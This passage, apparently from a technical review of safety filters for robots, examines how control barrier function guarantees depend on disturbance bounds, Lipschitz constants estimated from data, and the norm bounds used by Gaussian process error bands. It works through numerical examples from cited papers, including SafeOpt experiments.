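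Dependence also changes how exceedances are spread over a run. They come in bunches, so a short run is more likely to have none. But when a gust does exceed the bound, it does so for two seconds instead of one step, and a lasting push is the kind that carries a robot past a wall. (Some statistical methods allow for dependent data.)

The residuals must also come from the conditions in which the machine will run. In another experiment, Emam and colleagues multiplied the robots' commands by 0.8 in one quarter of the arena, so the robots moved a fifth slower than commanded there. A box fitted only to data from the other three quarters would have missed this slowdown, however many readings the team took. The team avoided the problem by sending the robots where the estimate was least certain. Their method assumes that the disturbance at each place stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover a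 floor that becomes wet later.

The controller is one of these conditions. In the Robotarium data, the size of the disturbance was correlated with the command. Suppose a robot loses 20 per cent of its commanded speed to slipping wheels. A controller that commands at most 0.1 m/s produces residuals of up to 0.02 m/s. One that commands up to 0.4 m/s produces residuals of up to 0.08 m/s, four times the bound an engineer would take from the first controller's data. Even changing the margin changes the commands, and therefore the residuals.

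Emam and colleagues model the disturbance as a fraction of the command, which carries over better from one speed to another. But the disturbance is then zero when the command is zero, so the model assumes the robot can always stop at once.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) estimates the gap between a simulation and the real machine from a set of samples and adds it to the simulation as a disturbance. Engineers can then check further controllers in simulation. For controllers that have never run on the real machine, the paper claims only that this check increases confidence that they will perform similarly on it.

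### Tuning on hardware until trials succeed

Engineers can also adjust the margin on the machine itself until it behaves well. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) did this systematically with a four-legged robot in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*. They used preference-based learning, in which a person compares the robot's behaviour under different settings and an algorithm uses the answers to choose new ones. *POLAR* (2022), which describes a software toolbox for this kind of learning, explains that cautious uncertainty bounds often make a robot perform worse, and that this trade-off is hard to optimise numerically because performance is partly subjective.

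*POLAR* presents the method as preserving the safety guarantees, which is true only if every setting the person can choose has a large enough margin for the real disturbance. The person's preference for one way of walking over another isn't evidence about the largest push the robot will meet.

Successful trials are evidence, but there are usually too few of them. Ten successes in a row are consistent, at 99 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 37 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if an engineer tries several settings and accepts the first that passes ten trials. If every setting fails in a fifth of all runs, each has an 11 per cent chance of passing, and an engineer who tries up to ten settings has a 68 per cent chance of finding one that passes. Running new trials after the tuning removes this bias, but it takes 459 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence level,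 that the failure rate is at most one per cent.

Such trials also test the whole machine, which can pass them even if the disturbance bound is false. Passing is therefore some evidence that the machine is safe in those conditions, but little evidence that the bound holds.

### Constants picked for a simulation

Das and colleagues assume two known constants: δ_b, which limits the size of the model error, and δ_L, which their proof uses as a limit on how quickly the error changes over time. For a simulated drone that must avoid an obstacle, they choose δ_L = δ_b = 0.1. They then add drag and weaken the drone's inputs, varying the coefficients but keeping the error within both limits. The ordinary filter fails to keep the drone safe, while their filter avoids the obstacle in ten variations.

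This simulation tests the algebra but not the bound. According to the theorem, the drone avoids the obstacle if the error stays within the limits set by the constants, and the simulation keeps it within them. The test is worth running because a collision would have revealed a mistake in the proof or the code, or a time step that was too long. But no result could have shown that 0.1 is too small for a real drone, because the disturbance didn't come from one. The cart simulation by van Wijk and colleagues has the same limitation, since its disturbance is a sine wave whose amplitude equals the bound. Adding recorded errors to the simulation, as the engineers did for the truck, would also test the bound.

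In their other example, in which one car follows another, Das and colleagues got the constants δ_L = 26 and δ_b = 12 by simulating "possible scenarios". The simulated error is half the commanded acceleration plus two terms that are tiny for a car of ordinary mass. An error of 12 m/s² therefore requires a command of about 24 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. The method is also circular, because the error depends on the controller's commands, and the filter that shapes those commands uses δ_L. Das and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be difficult to estimate in practice, and leave removing the need for them to future work.

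### Noise with no finite bound

Engineers often model noise as Gaussian, but a Gaussian variable can take any value, so no finite δ bounds it. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, note that under unbounded noise the state will eventually leave the safe set with probability one. When the safe set is bounded, this happens because the noise has at least some fixed chance of pushing the state out at every step, so the chance of staying in shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

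Probabilistic barrier functions guarantee safety only for a limited number of steps. At every safe state, at least one input must satisfy the barrier condition with a probability of at least 1 − p. If the filter always chooses such an input, the state stays in the safe set for H steps with a probability of at least (1 − p)^H.

To find a suitable input, the filter needs other information about the noise. One version uses the mean and variance of the next value of h. By Cantelli's inequality, for any distribution, the barrier condition fails with probability at most p if the mean satisfies it with √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations to spare. For p = 10 per cent, this margin is three standard deviations. For 99 per cent safety over 1,000 steps, p must be about 0.001 per cent, which requires 315. If the engineer knew that the next value of h was Gaussian, 4.3 would be enough, and the rest of the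 margin is needed only because the engineer doesn't know how likely extreme values are.

Other versions use samples of the noise. In one, the formula that gave 4,603 above also gives the number of samples required in the one-dimensional case. Another uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the terms containing the noise to be bounded. The Gaussian noise in the paper's simulation is unbounded, so strictly the result doesn't apply there unless the noise is truncated.

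The simulated robot walked along a corridor for 20 steps with p = 10 per cent, which guarantees only a 12 per cent chance of staying safe throughout. Far fewer runs failed than the guarantee allowed. The team also tested the Hoeffding version on a real four-legged robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp, using noise data from 5,000 steps on the same course. The robot succeeded in four of five runs, but with an ordinary filter it consistently left the safe set. The theory assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every place and time, which is doubtful on a ramp covered with slippery plates.

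### Designs that claim to need no bound

Several designs from 2025 claim to keep the original safe set without prior knowledge of the disturbance. They replace the fixed margin with a term that grows without limit as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, introduce the idea with a one-dimensional equation that also fits the robot at the wall. At distance x, let the lowest velocity the filter permits be u = −αx + β/x, where β is a positive constant. Under a constant push of size D towards the wall, the robot comes to rest at

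x = (√(D² + 4αβ) − D)/(2α).

The robot stops short of the wall for every D, and the engineer doesn't need to know D to run the filter. With α = 1 per second and β = 0.01 m²/s, the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall with no push, 3 centimetres under a push of 0.3 m/s, and 3 millimetres under a push of 3 m/s.

But the robot still needs a top speed of at least D to hold that position, so a robot limited to 0.25 m/s crosses the boundary under a push of 0.3 m/s. *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar term and extends it to machines whose inputs affect h only indirectly, as a car's engine force affects its distance to the car ahead. Its theorem places no limit on the input, and assumes that the disturbance has some finite bound, that the state starts strictly inside the safe set, and that the controller's output changes smoothly enough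 with the state. The paper mentions white noise as a disturbance whose bound is often unknown, but Gaussian white noise has no finite bound, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

*Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) also aims to enforce safety without prior knowledge of the disturbance, but its proof uses a finite bound η and a starting state inside the safe set. In all three designs, the engineer no longer has to know the bound, but the machine must have enough force to overcome the largest disturbance, and checking that it does requires an estimate of the bound.

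If a digital controller sends 50 commands a second, a push of 3 m/s can carry the robot 6 centimetres between commands, which is enough to cross the last 3 millimetres and pass the wall. Beyond the wall 1/x is negative, so the condition would permit the robot to keep going. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ), where σ is a small positive constant, so that the term stays finite at the edge. For the robot, the term at the wall is then β/σ, so it can cancel a push no larger than that. The researchers say the "known upper bound" of the disturbance should guide the choice of σ.

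## Why Lipschitz constants are hard to bound from data

Engineers can check a barrier condition at only a finite number of states, but the safe set contains infinitely many. A Lipschitz constant lets them extend the check to the states in between, because it limits how much a function can change between nearby states. If their estimate is smaller than the true constant, the condition can fail between two states where it held. Data alone can't rule this out, since the function may be steepest where nobody sampled it.

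### How the constant covers the gaps between samples

Suppose the engineer has fixed the controller, so that each state x leads to one next state f(x). Without a margin, the discrete-time barrier condition is h(f(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x). Let L_h and L_f be Lipschitz constants of h and f. Moving a distance ε away from a sample changes the left side by at most L_h·L_f·ε and the right side by at most (1 − γ)·L_h·ε. If every sample satisfies the condition with at least δ to spare, a state within ε of a sample satisfies it with at least

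δ − L_h·(L_f + 1 − γ)·ε

to spare. The condition therefore holds everywhere if no state is further than δ/(L_h·(L_f + 1 − γ)) from a sample.

A robot moves along a 10-metre line, and h is its distance from a wall, so L_h = 1. With γ = 0.2, L_f = 1.5 and δ = 5 centimetres, every state must lie within 2.2 centimetres of a sample, which takes 230 samples. If the true L_f is 3, the line needs 380 samples, and with only 230 the condition could fail by up to 3.3 centimetres halfway between two samples.

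The number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. With the same constants, a grid over two variables that each have a range of 10 needs about 106,000 samples, and a grid over four such variables needs about 45 billion.

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed by dividing the safe set into layers according to the value of h. Far from the edge, h can drop a lot in one step without the state leaving the set, so the samples there can be further apart. In the paper's two-dimensional example, a check with 32 layers took about 274,000 samples, while uniform spacing would have taken 2.8 million. The spacing in every layer still depends on L_h and L_f.

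A Lipschitz constant can also extend measurements of model error from the training points to the rest of a region. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) bounds the error of a learned model by L·b + e, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the error, b is the greatest distance from any point in the region to the nearest training point, and e is the largest error at any training point. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.19, b = 0.36 and e = 0.12, so the bound is 0.19. If the true L were twice as large, the bound would have to be 0.26.

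### Why the largest sampled slope is too small

The obvious way to estimate a Lipschitz constant from data is to measure f at many states, compute the slope between each pair of samples (the difference in f divided by the distance between the states), and take the largest slope. Without noise, this estimate is never larger than the true constant.

To prove this, let L* be the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of f. By definition, ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L*·‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y. Dividing by the distance shows that the slope between any two distinct states is at most L*, so the largest slope in the data is also at most L*.

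The largest slope between sampled points is usually smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows that the slope of a smooth, single-output function between two distinct points can equal its Lipschitz constant only if the function is a straight line between them. For any other such function, every sampled slope is smaller than the constant. An underestimate is unsafe because it leads to a coarser grid or a thinner margin.

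Choosing pairs at random increases the shortfall, because most pairs are far apart and the slope between distant points averages out the steep parts. The function sin(10x)/10 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the slope between two samples 5 units apart is at most 0.04.

Noise can instead raise the estimate. If each measurement of a constant function is accurate to within 0.001, two samples 0.001 apart can show a slope of 2. The increase may happen to make the estimate large enough, but it may also make it too large to be useful.

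### Steep regions that the samples miss

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a slope of at most 1, except on a tent-shaped bump 0.01 wide and 0.02 high, whose sides have a slope of 4. If an engineer takes 100 samples at random, each one misses the bump with probability 0.99, so all of them miss it with probability 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If they all miss, the largest sampled slope is at most 1, and the engineer can't tell from the data that the true Lipschitz constant is 4.

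A steep region is much harder to find in higher dimensions. In a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a region with sides of length 0.1 fills one ten-thousandth of the volume. It takes about 46,000 random samples to have a 99 per cent chance that at least one falls in that region. In six dimensions, it takes about 4.6 million. One sample in the region may not reveal how steep it is, because estimating a slope requires two samples and the second may be far away.

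A regular grid with 0.1 spacing would be certain to hit the four-dimensional region with about 10,000 samples, but the engineer would have to know in advance that no steep region is narrower than 0.1.

No method can guarantee an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant from finitely many samples without an assumption about the function. Even if the samples are noise-free, the function could have a narrow, arbitrarily steep bump between two of them. The bump wouldn't change the samples, so it wouldn't change any estimate computed from them, but it could make the true constant larger than that estimate.

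In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) argues that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can't be estimated from noisy simulations while some inputs remain unsampled, because the constant depends on the whole input space. Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound instead. For each candidate constant, the method finds the best-fitting function whose Lipschitz constant is no larger than the candidate, and rejects the candidate if that function fits the data poorly. This test can rule out small constants but never large ones, because allowing the function to change faster never makes the best fit worse.

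The word "upper" in the paper's title refers to a possible use of the lower bound. Keslin notes that a larger error allowance α makes the bound more likely to exceed the true constant. But the definition guarantees only that the bound lies below the true constant with a probability of at least 1 − α. With α = 90 per cent, the bound could lie below the true constant anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the time. Keslin sets out to prove that, as the number of sampled inputs grows, the probability that the method rejects any given constant below the true one approaches 1. This describes only the long run, so an engineer can't use it to work out how far below the true constant the bound may lie with the data at hand.

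Engineers can't do without such assumptions either. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study machines that learn while staying in a region already known to be safe. They prove that once this region is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if data from inside improve the model outside, which requires some assumption of continuity. The machine collects no data outside the region, so it can't check whether the assumed Lipschitz constant is large enough there.

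### Multiplying by a safety factor

The simplest correction is to multiply the largest sampled slope by a factor r greater than 1. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces this estimator to a 1973 paper by Strongin and notes that most methods for functions of unknown form extend it. The estimate is high enough if the true constant is at most r times the largest sampled slope. If the samples miss the bump in the function with the bump, a factor of 2 gives an estimate of at most 2, but the true constant is 4.

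Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid such estimates, calling them "provably unreliable". One of the functions they use to test their own method was designed in earlier work to make this kind of estimate fail.

In one dimension, an engineer who knows a limit K on the second derivative can add a correction to the largest slope between neighbouring samples to get a guaranteed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The slope of the line joining two neighbouring samples equals the derivative at some point between them. Elsewhere in that gap, the derivative differs from this slope by at most K times the width of the gap. If K = 20 and the samples are spaced 0.01 apart across the whole interval, the true constant is therefore at most 0.2 more than the largest slope between neighbours.

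But the engineer must also find a value for K. For the bump, even with its corners rounded, K must be above 400, because the slope climbs from 0 to 4 over an interval shorter than 0.01. An engineer who hasn't seen the bump has no reason to choose such a large K.

### Extrapolating from batches of maximum slopes

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, offers a way to estimate how far the largest slope might rise with more data. Knuth and colleagues apply it as follows:

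1. Draw a batch of random pairs of states and record the largest slope in the batch.
2. Repeat this for many batches, which gives a list of maximum slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. This distribution has a finite upper limit, and the fitted limit is the first estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
4. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted distribution with the data, and stop if the fit is poor.
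5. Add a multiple of the fit's standard error to the estimate, so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability.

If the fitted limit is 1.40 and its standard error is 0.05, the estimate at 95 per cent probability is 1.40 + 1.645 × 0.05, or 1.48. The planning method needs three such constants, so the guarantee for the whole system holds with a probability of only 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

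The method assumes that the samples are independent, that the true dynamics are deterministic, and that the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. According to extreme value theory, if the maxima approach a limiting distribution as the batches grow, that distribution belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper limit. Passing the test in step 4 means only that the data don't clearly contradict the fit. Knuth and colleagues also point out that the stated probability holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

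This limit matters when a function is steepest in a small region. Fifty batches of 100 pairs contain 10,000 states. If the function is steepest in the four-dimensional region with sides of 0.1, there is a 37 per cent chance that every state misses it. The fit may still look excellent, because it accurately describes the gentler part of the function. An estimate with a nominal 95 per cent probability of being large enough could therefore be too small in more than a third of cases.

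Some methods use an estimated Lipschitz constant inside another statistical guarantee. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, design controllers from sampled trajectories of a system with unknown dynamics. They tighten the constraint at each sample by an amount proportional to the Lipschitz constant, which they estimate with extreme value theory. The tightening makes the result valid for the whole state space with confidence 1 − β. That confidence holds only if the estimate is large enough, so an engineer must add the chance of an underestimate to β.

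An error in the Lipschitz constant changes the required tightening more in higher dimensions, because the same number of samples leaves much larger gaps. In the simplest case, with one unknown to solve for, 4,603 samples drawn uniformly from a unit cube give 99 per cent confidence. The required tightening is then 0.001 times the Lipschitz constant in one dimension and 0.18 times in four.

### Smoothing the distribution of slopes

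Chakrabarty and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which turns a list of numbers into a smooth curve showing how common each value is. They compute the slope between every pair of samples, place a small bell-shaped curve over each slope and add the curves together. Their estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the largest slope at which the sum is still above a small cut-off. Because the curves extend past the largest sampled slope, the estimate is usually larger than that slope.

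They tested the method on five functions of one variable, with 100 or 500 samples and 100 runs for each setting. Every estimate exceeded the true constant. For |cos(πx)|, whose constant is 3.14, the average estimate from 100 samples was 3.36 with a cut-off of 0.01 and 3.53 with a cut-off of 0.0001.

These results are encouraging for functions of one variable with no very narrow features. The samples must also come from the right region, because Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the function is as steep somewhere among the samples as anywhere else. Their example, 1.5·sin(x), reaches its maximum steepness at zero, so samples on both sides of zero are enough. For an unknown function, the engineer can't confirm this assumption from the samples.

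The paper also proves that, with enough samples, the largest sampled slope is unlikely to fall more than a chosen amount below the true constant. The theorem doesn't show that the smoothed estimate lies above the true constant. To halve the chosen amount at the same confidence, the theorem requires about twice as many samples for a function of one variable and 128 times as many for a function of four.

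### Fitting local slopes by regression

*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proposes a method that also handles noise. It divides the input space into cells, fits a flat surface to the samples in each cell by least squares, and uses the steepest slope as its estimate. Fitting a surface averages out the noise, so two noisy samples that lie close together no longer dominate the result. The method is also faster than comparing every pair of samples. With 100,000 samples there are about 5 billion pairs, but the work for the regression grows only in proportion to the number of samples.

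The estimate approaches the true constant as the number of samples grows, but with finitely many samples it may be too low. In one dimension and without noise, the fitted slope in each cell is a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of samples, so it cannot exceed the true constant.

The paper also proves lower bounds on the number of samples that any method needs to reach a given accuracy. Huang, whose thesis covers the same work, explains that this number grows at least exponentially with the number of input variables, with or without Gaussian noise. The proofs assume a limit K on the second derivatives, so the difficulty remains even for smooth functions. The regression method achieves the best possible rate in both the noisy and noiseless cases.

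The reason is roughly the same as in the bump example. If the second derivatives can't exceed K, the slope needs a distance of about e/K to rise by e. With K = 10 and e = 1, a steep region can be about 0.1 wide, so a grid needs around 10 samples per input to find it. A car with five state variables and two commands has seven inputs, so the grid needs about 10^7, or 10 million, samples.

### When the formula is known

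Engineers who know a function's formula can bound its Lipschitz constant without sampling. Many barrier functions and learned models are neural networks, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple function to the results. Each matrix can stretch distances by at most a factor of its norm, and the usual simple functions don't stretch them. The product of the norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for all inputs, including untested ones.

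The product of the weight matrices' norms can be a very loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so the true constant is 0, but each of the two matrices has a norm of √2, which gives a bound of 2. In larger networks, the looseness can build up from layer to layer.

Tighter bounds take more computing. Huang notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Knuth and colleagues considered a method that gives tight upper bounds, but it couldn't handle networks as large as theirs, so they also estimated the constants of their network models with extreme value theory. Another shortcut is to compute the network's gradient at the points of a grid and take the largest. This works when there are few inputs,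 but it again gives a lower estimate, because the gradient may be larger between the points.

Having a formula also doesn't help unless someone uses it correctly, which Li and colleagues didn't do for h in their cruise-control simulation.

A bound computed from a network's weights applies only to the network. If the network models a robot, the bound limits how fast the model's predictions change, but the real robot's Lipschitz constant remains unknown.

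### How two barrier papers obtain the constant

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, compute a barrier function from sampled steps of a system without using its equations. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with samples at the corners. They tighten the barrier condition at each corner by b·L·c, where b is an upper bound on the slope of the barrier function, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and c is the longest side of the triangle. The condition then holds throughout the triangle.

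The proof assumes a "known (but not necessarily tight)" L. The paper calls this reasonable because many methods exist for estimating the constant from data, and cites five works, including those by Strongin and by Huang and colleagues. But none of the methods described above provides a guaranteed upper bound from finite data unless the engineer assumes something further about the function. If L is estimated with one of these methods, the "deterministic" guarantee in the paper's title depends on that further assumption or holds only with some probability.

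This problem doesn't arise in the paper's own examples, because their equations are known. In one of them, the next state is (0.5x₁ − 0.7x₂², 0.9x₂³ + x₁x₂), with both variables between −1 and 1. Differentiating gives a maximum slope of about 4.03, at two corners of the square, so the paper's value of L = 4.05 is a valid upper bound.

In the same example, Strong and colleagues sampled the square on a grid with a spacing of 0.02, which gives 10,201 noise-free samples. A data-based estimate, taken as the largest slope between any two samples, would have been about 3.90, still below the true constant. A safety factor of 1.04 would have been enough to correct it, but an engineer who had only the data would not have known that. Such a small factor is enough here because the function is smooth, has only two variables and is sampled densely up to the corners where it is steepest.

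Mulagaleti and Del Prete's certification algorithm first estimates L_h and L_f. Since h is a neural network with known weights, they recommend established methods for L_h. For L_f, they suggest sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest slope. They correctly describe the result as a lower bound, but their proof requires an upper bound. The algorithm then sets the spacing between samples to the largest value the proof allows for the estimated constants, which leaves no margin for an underestimate.

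The paper gives no safety factor or other correction, and describes the study of estimation methods as beyond its scope. As an alternative, it mentions combining a Lipschitz constant for the controller with the known dynamics, which would give a valid upper bound. But it doesn't say which method produced the value L_f = 1.4325 in its example. If that value came from sampled slopes, the proof doesn't certify the barrier function, even though every sample passed.

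The practical effect may be small in this case. In the check with 32 layers, if the true L_f were 1.5 times the value used, the barrier condition could fail by about 0.004 near the edge of the safe set, whereas h reaches 1.0 in the interior. Using the larger constant would take about 80 per cent more samples, in a check that took 15 seconds. With more state variables, the same correction would require far more extra samples, and a factor of 1.5 might still be too small.

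## Model-error bounds learned from data

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the model error can change, but an engineer with logged residuals can also estimate the error itself. The usual tool is Gaussian process regression, which predicts the error at every state and puts a band around the prediction, narrow near the data and wide far from it. A barrier filter can use half the width of this band as its model-error bound. To set the width, the engineer needs an upper limit on the error function's RKHS norm, a measure of the function's size and roughness. Engineers currently have no reliable way to find this limit for a real machine.

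### A predicted error and its standard deviation

The engineer first chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that sets how closely the errors at two states x and x′ are related. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)),

where s is the typical size of the error and ℓ, the length scale, is the distance over which errors stay similar. From N residuals y measured at known states, the regression computes a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ:

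μ(x) = k_N(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_N(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k_N(x)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of data points, k_N(x) holds those between x and each data point, and λ is the assumed variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the boat from the earlier examples is half a metre from the quay and drifts towards it 0.06 m/s faster than the model predicts. The engineer has chosen s = 0.1 m/s and ℓ = 2 metres, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s. There, the regression predicts an extra drift of 0.059 m/s with σ = 0.010. Two metres further out it predicts 0.036 m/s with σ = 0.080, and ten metres further out it predicts zero with σ = 0.100, as if there were no data.

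### How the band enters the barrier condition

If the true error never differs from μ by more than βσ, for some factor β, the filter can add μ to its model and use βσ as the model-error bound r in step 3 of the proof. The barrier condition becomes

⟨∇h(x), f̂(x, u) + μ(x, u)⟩ − ‖∇h(x)‖·βσ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the state has several components, each has its own band, and the chances that the bands fail add up. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) gives the general argument for robust control. The band defines a set of possible machines, and a controller that works for every machine in the set works for the real machine with at least the probability that the set contains it.

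With α(h) = h, the filter limits the boat's approach speed at the half-metre mark to 0.42 m/s if β = 2 and to 0.38 m/s if β = 5.7. Two metres further out, where σ is eight times larger, the margin βσ is 0.16 m/s for β = 2 and 0.46 m/s for β = 5.7.

### Bayesian and frequentist readings

The Bayesian reading treats the error function as random, and the kernel describes which functions are likely. At any one state, the true error has about a 95 per cent probability of lying within 2σ of the prediction. The probability that it does so at every state is lower. For 20 states far enough apart that their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 errors lie within 2σ is 39 per cent.

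A safety guarantee needs the frequentist interpretation of the error band, in which the machine's error function is fixed and only the measurement noise is random. The band must contain that function at every state simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise, where δ is small.

The Bayesian and frequentist readings assume different kinds of function. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues note in their 2025 survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, that a function drawn at random from the Bayesian model lies, with probability one, outside the space of functions that the frequentist theorem covers. Such a function has no finite RKHS norm, so no finite β would satisfy the theorem.

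### The formula for β

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that an engineer can compute from the data. For λ below one it is

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2·ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Extreme values of the noise must be no more likely than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. The determinant measures how much the engineer learns from the readings. With B = 2, R = √λ and δ = 1 per cent, the boat's single reading gives β = 5.7. Twenty readings at the same spot give 6.1, and 20 readings far apart give 12.1. More data therefore increases β, but it reduces σ near the readings.

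The formula still holds when the controller chooses where to collect data. But the noise in each reading must average zero given all earlier readings, and a two-second gust sampled every 0.02 seconds violates this condition. The error function must also stay the same over time.

### What the norm measures

For a function built from kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ a_i·k(x, x_i), the RKHS norm is given by

‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i·a_j·k(x_i, x_j).

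For the boat, a single bump 0.1 m/s high has a norm of 1, and no function with a norm of 1 exceeds 0.1 m/s anywhere. The norm also rises steeply with roughness. Under the boat's kernel, a long train of ripples in the error with a wavelength of 2.1 metres has about 3,000 times the norm of an equally high train with a wavelength of 6.3 metres. Ripples 0.1 mm/s high at the shorter wavelength therefore have about the same norm as ripples 0.3 m/s high at the longer one.

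No instrument on the boat could detect the short ripple, because the noise is a hundred times larger. The ripple would also hardly affect the boat, so a band computed without it would be only slightly wrong, but the theorem requires a B that includes it.

An engineer can measure wind force or braking loss, but the norm depends on the chosen kernel and on how the function varies between readings. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) review the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, such as limits over ever finer grids and weighted sums over frequencies, and conclude that none of them gives a way to derive a numerical upper bound from realistic knowledge about a machine, except in trivial cases. Numerical methods based on grids generally give only lower bounds, just as the largest sampled slope gives only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant.

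The 2021 paper says that the norm bound has a clear interpretation and that engineers might derive one from domain knowledge, but it leaves the method for future work. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) still consider it impossible to derive a reliable bound from established engineering knowledge.

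### What happens with β = 2

Published code usually avoids the problem by fixing β. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) found β set to 2, 3 or 4 in earlier work, and knew of no implementation of the algorithm they studied that used the theorem's value. Control engineers often fix β too, according to the 2021 paper. Since the theorem's β is never smaller than B, a value of 2 can match it only if the norm is below 2.

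To measure the effect, the 2024 team generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 on the interval from −2 to 2. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a band to each with β = 2, and checked whether the band contained the whole function. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands per function failed, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

All the readings came from between 0 and 1, so three quarters of the interval had no data. Far from the data, the band is ±2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach 10. Whether a function leaves the band there depends little on the noise, so some functions probably left it in almost every trial and others in almost none. The large standard deviation is consistent with this. The experiment mainly shows that β = 2 is too small where there is no data, which matters for a machine that enters new states.

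The team then used SafeOpt to test whether broken bands lead to unsafe decisions. This algorithm tunes a machine's settings by trying them out, and it must never try one whose performance falls below a threshold. It starts from settings known to be safe and adds a new one only if the lower edge of the band at a safe setting, minus a Lipschitz constant times the distance to the new setting, is above the threshold. Users can't adjust β during a trial period, because the first unsafe trial may damage the machine.

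On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. With the theorem's β and the true norm, none did. The paper's table of results shows that this function was the worst of 100:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
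| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The final performance is measured on a scale where the safety threshold is 0 and the best possible setting is 100 per cent.

These failure rates don't apply directly to barrier filters. SafeOpt makes a few separate trials, 20 per run in this study, and chooses the candidate whose value is most uncertain. A barrier filter uses its band at every control cycle, in states that depend on the main controller. As with any false bound, a band that doesn't contain the true function may do no harm. The study also used synthetic functions. But in both uses the guarantee requires the band to contain the true function, and setting β to 2 doesn't ensure that.

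### A wrong norm or a wrong kernel

In the row for B = 2.5, the formula is right but the norm bound is four times too small. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, although the team had set the failure allowance δ to 1 per cent. The average over all functions was within the allowance, at 0.859 per cent, but the theorem's limit of 1 per cent applies to each function, and an engineer with only one machine can't rely on an average.

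Choosing a very large B is impractical. Even with B set to the true norm, the band is so wide that 30 per cent of runs never started, and with B set to twice the true norm, 68 per cent never started. The theorem allowed about 10,000 unsafe runs in the million made with the true norm, but none occurred. An oversized band has a similar effect in a barrier filter, because the tightened condition may leave no permitted input.

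A mistake in the kernel can make every norm bound too small. Suppose the true error is a squared exponential bump with a length scale of 0.1. Its norm is 1 under a kernel with that length scale and s equal to the bump's height, but infinite under a kernel with a length scale of 0.15, because the smoother kernel cannot produce such a narrow bump.

Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of mistake with Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions than the squared exponential. When the regression used four times the true length scale, unsafe trials occurred even with the true norm. They report unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function can't fail less often than the average. When they used the squared exponential kernel on Matérn functions with the correct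 length scale, performance was about the same as with the right kernel. They suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

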